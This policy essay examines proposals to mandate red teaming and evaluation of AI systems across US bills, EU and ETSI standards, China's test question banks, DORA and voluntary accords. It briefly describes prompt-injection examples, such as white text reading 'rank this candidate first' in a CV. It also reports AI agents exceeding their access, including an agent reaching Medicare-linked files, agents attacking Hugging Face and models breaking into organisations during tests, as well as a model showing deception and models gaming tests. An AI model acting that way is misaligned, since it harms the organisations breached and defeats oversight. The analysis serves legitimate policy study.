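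Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to the press release that Targeted News Service carried, would require developers to get a licence for each advanced model before releasing it. Private verification organisations would do the testing, as they would under the FRONTIER Act. The government would therefore make the final decision, but people with its classified knowledge would not necessarily take part in the tests. If that knowledge is the main reason to involve the government, MONITOR's licensing makes less use of it than the weaker Hawley-Blumenthal programme would. Schiff's bill fits better with his own argument, which was about companies' incentives.

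| | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | American AI Security Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Jacobs (D), Maloy (R), Beyer (D) | Schiff (D) |
| Status | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee | Referred to two House committees | Discussion draft | Introduced 3 December 2026 |
| Who tests | An Energy Department programme | The NSA | Government evaluators inside companies | Private verification organisations |
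| What can stop a release | Refusal to take part | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations | Failure to meet federal standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Lack of a licence |

A much broader bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department wrote safety rules, and then require federal approval for each release. It would also permanently ban superintelligence, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

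Australia is also considering compulsory testing. Mills (2026), in *AI Evaluations Go Mandatory as Models Game Tests*, reports that proposed AI standards legislation would require frontier companies operating there to allow independent evaluation of their models and to notify the government rapidly of incidents. Support for the proposal grew after an OpenAI agent gained access to government files linked to an old data portal of Medicare, the public health insurer. Parliament had not passed the legislation by 11 November. The independent evaluator could be a private firm, so the plan may be closer to the FRONTIER Act than to government testing.

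### Would a government review take too long?

A 30-day review costs a developer a month of sales and may let a foreign rival that faces no review catch up. It also delays users who would benefit, including security teams that want a stronger model to find flaws in their own networks. Developers now release models in frequent small steps, so a full review of every version would be much more disruptive than one review a year.

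The proposals reduce this burden in different ways. Gottheimer's bill requires a new review only after a substantial modification, and OpenAI wants clear thresholds for when a later version needs another evaluation. The SAFE AI Act proposes having evaluators work inside the company, where they could begin testing during development and have less left to do at the end.

A deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but it also lets them release a model unexamined if the agency runs late. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed OpenAI's plan and pointed out that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep pace with every frontier release (*MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). If Congress cut CAISI's budget, the agency would miss more deadlines and developers could release more models unexamined, even with the law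 still in force.

The workload is manageable if the law covers few models. Suppose five developers each release a major model every three months. The agency would have 20 reviews a year and, if each took 30 days, fewer than two in progress on an average day. But if each developer also made a substantial modification every month, there would be about 80 reviews a year, with six or seven in progress at a time. If every review were extended to 60 days, the agency would need enough staff and equipment for about 13 at once. The definition of a substantial modification could therefore matter as much as the agency's budget.

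Hiring is the harder constraint. Hatheway notes that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector, for pay that universities can't match, and the government can't match it either. OpenAI wants CAISI to be able to hire quickly at competitive salaries, borrow experts and data from the security agencies, and use classified computers. It would postpone the compulsory test until CAISI could do all of this. That is prudent, but Congress could then postpone the test indefinitely by underfunding CAISI.

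ARI would start immediately with government examiners, because it sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. Private firms could take over some of the work later, but the government would always keep a share of it in every area of risk, partly so that it could reproduce the firms' results. ARI expects the government to run short of examiners before it runs short of expertise. The Institute for Security and Technology also thinks that, with only about five frontier developers, relying on government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing. Both arguments are convincing for the next few years, but they weaken if dozens of companies reach the frontier.

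### Could a president misuse the power to test?

An official who can delay a product worth billions of dollars has great influence over its developer. The official could delay a model because the developer criticised the president or refused a military contract, and cite a secret security finding as the reason. The developer might not be allowed to see the evidence, let alone dispute it in public.

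The restrictions of June 2026 made this worry less hypothetical. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the administration to raise concerns about its action against Anthropic. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, asked what factors officials were using and argued that people who develop and use AI keep their constitutional right to share and receive information. According to Mills, the Associated Press reported in November that officials had asked staff at CAISI, by then renamed CAISSI, to report informally to a White House office. Even a technically excellent test can lose its value as evidence if the testers' superiors want a particular answer.

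Supporters of a testing statute can reply that the government misuse critics fear is already possible. The administration restricted three models without a testing law, so defeating the bills wouldn't remove its influence. A statute could at least require published criteria, a deadline and a hearing before a judge. Under ARI's plan, an emergency order to halt a model would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to grant the extension.

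Anthropic's draft bill requires a judge's order before any halt. It would also bar every federal agency except the Commerce Department from seeking one, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Hashim objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) that the draft would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. ARI's version seems the better compromise, because it allows a quick halt but doesn't let an official keep it in place for long on his own authority.

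Licensing carries a larger risk of misuse than a review with a deadline. If a model needs approval, an official can block it by not answering. Under Gottheimer's bill, the developer could eventually release the model if the government didn't answer. A licensing law would need a deadline and a right of appeal to offer similar protection. The deadline would have to be short and appeals fast, because a model can be out of date within months.

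### Prospects after the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. They will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). When the new Congress meets in January, every bill that the old one hasn't passed will lapse. Sponsors of the four testing bills will then have to reintroduce three of them and introduce the SAFE AI Act for the first time.

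The Democratic majority is too small to legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic party. If President Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives. Trump has repeatedly resisted new regulation of AI. His administration is continuing with voluntary measures and has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

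Democrats haven't agreed on a bill either. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. The newest versions of the main bills, including Representative Lori Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act, would all leave stronger state laws in place, but Trahan's Republican co-author hasn't signed on to her changes. Some incoming committee chairs are also lobbying against a special AI committee that might take the subject away from them. Even uncontroversial bills move slowly. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven parts of an earlier AI package cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

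Republicans are more interested in testing than these obstacles suggest. Hawley, Lawler and Maloy have each backed compulsory testing, and more than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new caucus on AI safety. Voters are worried too, with 64 per cent of Americans in a September AP-NORC poll saying AI was developing too fast.

Of the four approaches, a review with a deadline looks the most likely to pass. It has sponsors from both parties, it resembles what the administration already does, and OpenAI has endorsed a version without the power to block a release. Licensing looks less likely because the president would have to sign a requirement that his own June order expressly disclaimed. The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other provisions would start 18 months after the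 president signed it. If he signed it in June 2027, they wouldn't apply until December 2028.

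## The case for technical standards and sector rules

The bills in Congress and the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply to the companies that train the most capable models, but many more companies build products on those models. A program that ranks job applicants can wrongly reject thousands of people, and an email assistant can leak a hospital's letters, even if the companies selling them have never trained a model. Supporters of technical standards want adversarial testing to become an ordinary engineering requirement for such products, as insulation testing is for kettles.

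Many flaws appear only in the finished product. The developer of a model can't try every mailbox, database or payment system that customers will connect to it, and may not know which mistakes are serious in a particular trade. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, give the example of a banking chatbot, which testers should attack with questions about banking and finance. They warn against using attack success rate alone to compare applications that do different jobs. Engineers in each field can list the useful attacks for banks, hospitals or recruiters, which a general law can't do. A small company can then follow their method instead of inventing its own.

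### What Article 15 leaves open

In the European Commission's text, *Article 15* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life cycle. The Act uses "high-risk" for AI in listed uses such as hiring or in regulated products such as medical devices.

Robustness mainly concerns errors and faults that occur without an attacker, such as a hiring tool misreading a CV with an unusual layout. Cybersecurity concerns outsiders who exploit a weakness to change what the system does. Where appropriate, providers must protect against tampering with training data or pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, flaws in the model, and inputs designed to make the model err, such as a CV with the words "rank this candidate first" hidden in white text.

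Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attack but doesn't mention red teaming. Article 9 requires providers to test these systems before release, against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance, but doesn't expressly require them to attack the systems as part of that testing.

In practice, a provider that had never attacked its hiring tool would struggle to convince a regulator that the tool was secure. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a check on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. This is sensible advice, but it is the institute's interpretation, which a court need not share.

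The Act also gives no figure for an appropriate level of security. If hidden instructions manipulate the hiring tool in two of 100 attempts, Article 15 does not settle whether the tool complies. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55's rules for general-purpose models. The Act's drafters left much of the detail to technical standards.

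### How a harmonised standard would supply the test

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are national standards organisations, to write standards for high-risk AI. National members comment on each draft during the enquiry stage. After a standard is published, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and if so cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard brings a presumption of compliance only after that citation. The presumption can cover Articles 9 to 15, according to the Commission's request to the standards bodies.

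Most companies will probably follow the standard rather than prove that their own method works, so its test could become the normal one across the EU even though the standard is voluntary.

The first standard to get through this process is EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a framework for the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers of high-risk systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives its date of entry into force as 14 October 2026. Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for testing before, during and after development, and to decide how often to test, but a company can have excellent procedures and still run weak attacks.

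The most important draft for red teaming is prEN 18282, on cybersecurity, which CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* presents as support for the security paragraph of Article 15. The draft defines indirect prompt injection as embedding instructions in data that an AI system later processes. This definition covers both the scammer's trick on the email assistant and the applicant's white text.

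According to the table of contents in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, the draft has a chapter on verification and testing. It covers when in the life cycle to test, which attacks are relevant, how to design and run a test, and what testers should assume the attacker knows. It also has clauses on "composite and red-team testing" and on acceptance criteria. The assumption about the attacker's knowledge can greatly change the result, because an applicant who sees only the upload page has far fewer options than a former employee who knows the tool's hidden instructions.

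The red-teaming clause takes up less than a page, so it can't contain detailed attack plans for hiring tools, medical devices and border-control systems. The draft also lets a provider replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable if it justifies the alternative in its technical documentation. Without some flexibility, a standard for so many products would require pointless tests. But this flexibility also means two providers could follow the same standard and carry out tests of very different quality.

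CEN and CENELEC sent the draft, prEN 18282, to enquiry on 7 May 2026 and plan to publish the standard on 12 January 2027. Under their decision to speed up their AI work, a draft that passes its enquiry can be published without a formal vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). If prEN 18282 follows that route, a gap that a national expert finds in the red-teaming clause may not be closed until the second edition.

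The other standards are also behind schedule. In July 2026 the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC had 35 documents in development, including those on risk management, human oversight and bias, according to the Luxembourg government data sheet *AI Act and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026).

Leaving the detail to standards bodies also raises a question of legitimacy, because unelected experts decide much of what the law requires in practice. According to a European Ombudsman case file, a complainant met the Commission in January 2025 to discuss the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. Access is also a problem, because companies have to buy copies of most European standards. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool is unlikely to pay to find out how its maker should have tested it.

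### New dates, and products that escape them

Providers of high-risk AI systems were due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed their duties, partly because the standards weren't ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

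The first date leaves little time for further delay. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, and it took effect about three months later. If the cybersecurity standard appears on schedule in January 2027 and the Commission takes as long to approve it, companies will have it by mid-April. The maker of a hiring tool would then have seven and a half months to find testers, attack the tool, fix it and test it again.

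Some products may avoid the requirements for years. The Act will apply to most high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the Omnibus, a company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling that type and model unchanged. A recruiter could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that its maker released in November 2027 and never tested to the new standard. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they haven't changed.

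This exemption suits machines better than software, because a lift's design may stay the same for ten years, while the maker of a hiring tool may replace its underlying model every few months. Regulators will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant change in design. If it doesn't, a product could keep its exemption even after its maker replaces the part most exposed to attack.

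The Omnibus also gives sector rules a larger role. It removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act applies directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit AI Act duties that overlap with equally protective sector law. A manufacturer would then deal with one set of rules and with inspectors who know its machines, though they may know much less about attacking a neural network.

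One part of the Omnibus already gives ordinary AI companies a strong reason to red team. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for that purpose and also general image generators that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such output, unless the provider has reasonable safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways. The Omnibus doesn't explicitly require red teaming, but a provider probably couldn't show that its safeguards meet this standard without trying to bypass them itself.

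### ETSI's baseline, clause by clause

A European standard for AI security already exists outside this process. ETSI, a standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, adopted EN 304 223 in December 2025. It applies to AI models and systems that companies deploy, whether or not the AI Act classes them as high-risk. The standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), follows the usual convention of using "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company can ignore a recommendation and still claim to conform, so the only tests it must carry out are those the standard states with "shall".

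| | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Developers test every model, application and system as part of a security assessment (5.2.5-1) | Developers share the findings with the organisations that will run the system (5.2.5-3) |
| Before deployment | The organisation running the system tests it, with the developer's support (5.2.5-2) | |
| Repeat testing | Developers and operators re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use (5.2.3-3) | Developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again (5.4.1-2) |
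| Testers | | Developers and operators use independent security testers with relevant skills (5.2.5-2.1) |
| What to look for | | Developers check whether outputs reveal non-public parts of the model or its training data, or give users unintended influence over the system (5.2.5-4 and 5.2.5-4.1) |

The developer of the email assistant would have to test it before selling it, and the hospital would have to test it again before switching it on. The second test is valuable because the hospital's version has access to real mailboxes and may have permissions that the developer never tried. Either organization would also have to re-run evaluations on any existing language model it chose for the job, rather than rely on the results from the model's maker.

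The standard requires much less after that. A developer that built its own model could test it once, using only its own staff, release a major update without retesting, and still meet every mandatory provision on testing. It would, however, have to analyse the security risks of any new setting. The provisions do not use the term "red teaming" and set no minimum number of hours or attacks. Another provision (5.1.2-2) requires developers and operators to design systems that withstand adversarial attacks, so an assessor could reasonably ask how they know theirs do.

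Companies that sell testing tend to describe the standard as stricter than it is. Woolslayer (2026), writing for HackerOne, which sells AI red teaming, states in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that ETSI requires organisations to treat major updates as effectively new releases, but the clause uses the word "should". He acknowledges that the standard isn't itself a requirement and that it only recommends independent testers.

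National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting standard, but that deadline didn't require companies to follow EN 304 223. The Estonian catalogue entry lists no underlying directive or regulation, and a company that conforms to the standard gets no presumption that it complies with the AI Act. But the standard is free to download, which makes it easy for a buyer to copy into a contract.

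### What an ISO certificate covers

When a company advertises certified AI, it usually means certification to ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard from the two main international standards bodies. The standard specifies a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. One of its controls requires the organisation to define how it will verify and validate its AI systems and to set criteria for doing so, but it doesn't prescribe a red-team exercise. A related standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates.

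A certificate can therefore show that the maker of the hiring tool has a testing procedure and follows it, but not that anyone tried the white-text attack or that the attack failed. Buyers who want those details should ask for the test report.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series is closer to what a tester needs. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) adapts an established series on software testing to AI systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* covers red teaming, including terminology, how to identify risks and ways of attack, and how to plan and carry out an exercise. Part 7 is still at an early stage. ISO and IEC registered the project in April 2025, and the project page in DIN's *Artificial intelligence* still listed it as an approved work item in late August 2026.

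Even when finished, Part 7 will be a technical specification that offers guidance, so a company couldn't fail it the way it could fail a product test. It could still be very useful by giving people a common vocabulary. A buyer could require "a red-team assessment planned and reported under Part 7" and know roughly what to expect.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8* may make test results more comparable. It includes requirements and guidance on assessing the quality and safety of systems that answer written prompts with text, and red teaming is one of the methods it covers. Singapore proposed the project because it wanted standardised approaches to benchmarking and red teaming, according to Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems*. A working group has prepared a draft.

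### NIST recommends red teaming but doesn't require it

NIST does not require red teaming, though firms that sell it in the United States sometimes tell customers that it does. They usually have in mind AI 600-1, the generative AI profile that NIST published in July 2024 as a companion to its AI Risk Management Framework. The profile describes 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions for managing them. One is to red team a system for vulnerability to prompt injection and data poisoning, and for its usefulness in attacks on other systems.

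The NIST profile is voluntary, like the framework, and NIST can't fine a company that ignores it. The profile can be mistaken for a set of requirements because NIST writes its suggestions as instructions that begin with verbs such as "perform" and "document".

A law can reward companies for following NIST's guidance, as the Texas act does, and a contract can require them to follow it. If a hospital's contract requires its supplier to carry out the red-teaming actions in NIST AI 600-1, a supplier that skips them has broken the contract. This contractual duty covers only that supplier and that system.

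NIST's later documents are also guidance. In January 2025 it issued a second draft on managing the misuse of the most capable models, and in December 2025 a preliminary profile that applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It has also been preparing AI versions, known as overlays, of the security controls in its SP 800-53. The overlays matter more to suppliers because federal agencies already have to use those controls. If an overlay calls for adversarial testing and an agency adopts it, the agency's contractors may have to do the testing even if Congress never passes an AI law.

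### China's question banks

China has already specified a test in more detail than European and American documents do. Its national standard GB/T 45654-2025, on basic security requirements for generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. The letter T marks the standard as recommended, but a company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has little practical choice about following it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment of public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and the standard describes how to carry one out.

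The provider prepares a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, which range from discrimination and breaches of privacy to content that the government regards as a threat to state power or socialist values. Testers put at least 1,000 of the questions to the service, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable.

Two further banks, each of at least 500 questions, test refusals. One contains requests the service ought to decline, and the service should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions sampled from it. The other contains questions the service ought to answer, on subjects such as Chinese history and culture or people's age and health, and the service may refuse no more than 5 per cent of those. Without this second limit, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused almost everything.

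China's standard shows that a government can write a testing duty that thousands of companies understand and can afford. An official can count the questions, check the arithmetic and ask for a missing category. The test of wrongful refusals is a good idea, and other countries could adopt it without China's list of forbidden content.

The Chinese test is much closer to a benchmark than to a red team. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, even if all 100 concern the same serious danger. The provider also writes the questions, so it can choose easy ones within each category. The pass rate doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve, because an attacker who is refused will rephrase the request or try another language, and the test includes no such follow-up. The test would be a reasonable minimum for a consumer chatbot, but it would reveal little about the safety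 of an email assistant, whose worst failures involve acting on a stranger's instructions.

### How European banks hire their attackers

A law can require a realistic attack without listing test questions or setting a pass rate. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), for example, has applied since 17 January 2025 and requires threat-led penetration testing at selected financial companies. Testers study the criminals or foreign agencies likely to attack a particular company, then imitate their methods against it.

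A supervisor chooses which financial companies to test, based on their importance and exposure to risk. Each must be tested at least every three years, though the supervisor can change the interval. The test covers several or all of the company's critical or important functions, such as payments, and runs on the live systems that customers use. The company proposes the scope, and the supervisor must approve it. If an outside supplier runs part of a critical function, the company must include that supplier in the test.

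A small control team inside the bank manages the exercise and keeps it secret from the staff who defend the systems. An outside intelligence provider works out who might attack and how. The red team then attacks for at least 12 weeks, the minimum set by detailed EU rules adopted in 2025. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together, and the bank sends the authorities a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

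DORA also requires testers to have proven expertise in threat intelligence and red teaming, a good reputation, and insurance against the damage they might cause. A bank may use its own staff if the supervisor agrees and the staff have no conflict of interest, but it must hire outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers.

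The authority confirms that the bank carried out the test properly, and supervisors follow up on the repairs. The bank doesn't pass or fail based on how many attacks succeed, and a long list of findings isn't itself a breach of the law, as in the invented statute on email assistants. Legislators who want to require AI red teaming could copy most of this arrangement, including the approved scope, the qualified testers and the duty to plan repairs.

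AI rules couldn't copy DORA's three-year timetable, because an AI product may change more in that time than a bank's payment system does. It may run on several successive models, and a test result from the first may not apply to the last. Many makers of hiring tools also couldn't afford a 12-week attack, and there aren't enough skilled testers to attack every high-risk system. DORA offers a partial solution by reserving the intensive exercise for selected companies and requiring most others to run simpler tests every year on systems that support critical functions. AI rules could require a modest test of every high-risk product after each major change, and a long attack only on the few whose failure would do the most damage.

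DORA doesn't specifically require testers to attack AI models. A model that a bank uses to approve payments may fall within the test's scope, but testers who find it easier to get in with a stolen password may never attack the model. The bank could then complete an excellent test without learning whether a customer can persuade the model to approve a payment it should refuse.

### Buyers and insurers

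In April 2025 the White House budget office told US federal agencies, in memorandum M-25-21, to test high-impact AI before using it. An agency that can't inspect a supplier's code has to test the system another way, such as by querying it and observing its answers. The memorandum binds agencies and not their suppliers, but a supplier that refuses to help with the test may lose the sale. The testing doesn't have to be red teaming, and its quality depends on officials who know what to ask for.

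Insurers can refuse to cover a company that hasn't tested its product, or charge it more. Some have begun by excluding AI from their policies. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses from the data company Verisk to general liability policies to exclude harm caused by generative AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, instead sells cover tied to its own standard for AI agents, which includes adversarial testing by outsiders.

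Insurance works best where losses are frequent enough to price. An insurer could learn within a few years whether companies that test their email assistants have fewer leaks, and set premiums accordingly. It has no comparable record for rare catastrophes, and an insurer whose liability is capped at $50 million has little reason to care whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion.

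## The case against a binding mandate

Most opponents of a binding mandate want developers to red team their models but object to a law that compels it. They would rely instead on company promises and existing laws that punish harm. The Trump administration has mostly taken this side. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, recalls that Trump treated Biden's requirement to share test results as a threat to innovation and to America's lead over China.

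### Rules that date and tests that become targets

Test methods change faster than legislators and standards bodies can write rules. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but the cybersecurity standard that should explain its Article 15 isn't due until January 2027. Meanwhile, developers have moved from chatbots to agents that can act together, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. A test written for a single chatbot would have missed that danger.

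Administrations of both parties have accepted the argument that federal regulation can't keep up with new AI models, so companies have to monitor themselves. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, finds this premise behind both the 2023 commitments and Trump's new accord with AI companies. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, said the accord was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come.

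A law can avoid much of this problem by requiring companies to test without specifying how, as the EU does with its requirement for "state of the art" testing. Another approach is to involve companies in setting the standards. AI companies had offered the G7 governments a common framework for doing so, and Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting it if government and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Companies could then help update the tests quickly, and an agency could act against any company that skipped them.

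However, much of the groundwork for such a system is missing. In its markup of OpenAI's plan for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the plan's severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on earlier steps that the plan doesn't spell out.

Critics also warn that companies will aim to pass a compulsory test and do no more. The economist Charles Goodhart observed more generally in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. Suppose a law published 1,000 attacks and required models to block 95 per cent of them. A developer whose model blocked 88 per cent could train it on those attacks until it blocked 99 per cent. The model would pass, but new attacks might succeed almost as often as before. The developer would also have little reason to hire a better red team, since that team could only find more flaws.

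This argument is good against a fixed, published test but much weaker against requiring tests at all. The EU's threat-led tests for banks, for example, have no fixed list of attacks and no pass mark to aim for. Companies that set their own tests face the same temptation to aim for a pass, and they can make the test even easier.

### Who can afford to comply

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. He has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that form an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he also doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions that would let them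 agree to limit development.

The cost of testing doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's revenue. If outside testing of a new model costs $2 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01 per cent of that revenue on the test, while a start-up with $20 million spends 10 per cent.

A mandate could also impose duties that developers of open-weight models can't meet. Anyone can download and modify these models, and the developer can't recall the copies, so it could not monitor every user or repair safeguards after release. A company that sells access to its model can still add a filter or withdraw the model. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that if Congress wrote the largest developers' existing controls into law, open-weight and mid-sized developers would bear the full cost of building the same systems.

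Legislators can exempt small companies, as California, New York and Illinois do with their revenue thresholds. The EU's threshold depends on computing power, so a small but well-funded developer can still be required to test, though the Code of Practice may let it use simpler methods. The fact that open-weight models cannot be recalled is also a reason to test them more thoroughly before release.

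Informal oversight can favour large companies too. In August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy with the secrecy. A statute would at least be public, so these companies could read the rules.

Opponents also worry about foreign competition. Sanger writes that the administration argues regulation invites China to overtake the United States. But Chinese companies already need a security assessment before they launch many public chatbots, so a duty to test wouldn't by itself put American developers at a disadvantage, though the Chinese test is much cheaper than a serious red-team exercise.

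### Do liability and reputation do the job already?

A company that expects to pay for a leak has a reason to test its email assistant even without a government order. Sacks argues that existing security laws would punish companies that neglect such problems, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*. Ferguson and Trump have promised to enforce existing law strictly, and a new federal task force is considering how liability law could apply to AI companies.

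Reputation also gives companies a reason to act on bad results. In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Sanger, the model had shown high levels of what the company called deception. No statute required OpenAI to withhold it. The decision is probably the best evidence for the voluntary approach, because a developer gave up a valuable product after its own tests went badly.

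Safety advocates reply that liability applies only after the damage is done. This may be tolerable for email assistants, because companies can learn from many small leaks. It is much less tolerable for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, because the company could not pay the victims in full.

Liability also depends on victims noticing the harm, because a company can't sue over a break-in it doesn't know about. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, some of the organisations that OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into during tests never noticed.

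The reach of existing law is also uncertain. Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that consumer-protection liability extends to what a company's AI agents do, but that criminal hacking law may not be so broad. He also recalls that Ferguson took a narrow view of the FTC's powers when he dissented from its 2024 action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. Ferguson argued that an "unfair" practice requires proof of substantial injury that consumers couldn't avoid. By that standard, a failure to red team would probably not be unfair until it caused such an injury.

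### One national rule or several state laws

Many companies object more to having different rules in each state than to regulation itself. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that 50 sets of rules would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. It directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome of those laws. It also threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states, and asked officials to draft a national law that would override conflicting state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

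An executive order can't repeal a state law, though Congress can override it or a court can strike it down. SB 53 still took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, and Illinois and California have since passed their audit laws.

The order also required the FTC to explain when state rules on AI outputs conflict with the federal ban on deception. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency has proposed a policy statement warning companies that they may deceive consumers if they "alter or steer" outputs to comply with laws such as Colorado's. This could complicate red teaming for bias. If testers find that a hiring tool discriminates, the company may have to change its outputs to comply with state law, and the FTC might then object to the change. The warning matters little for tests involving cyberattacks or weapons.

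A single rule would be simpler, but the New York and Illinois laws on frontier models already follow California's closely, and a developer can meet both New York's deadline for reporting incidents and California's longer one. The argument for uniformity supports a strong national testing law as much as a weak one. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, criticised the administration's national plan for leaving accountability voluntary. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their duties, the rules would be uniform mainly because developers had fewer duties.

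### What the White House Accord asks of companies

The main alternative to a mandate is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement signed on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Later statements list xAI as SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both made the 2023 commitments.

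The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
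- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

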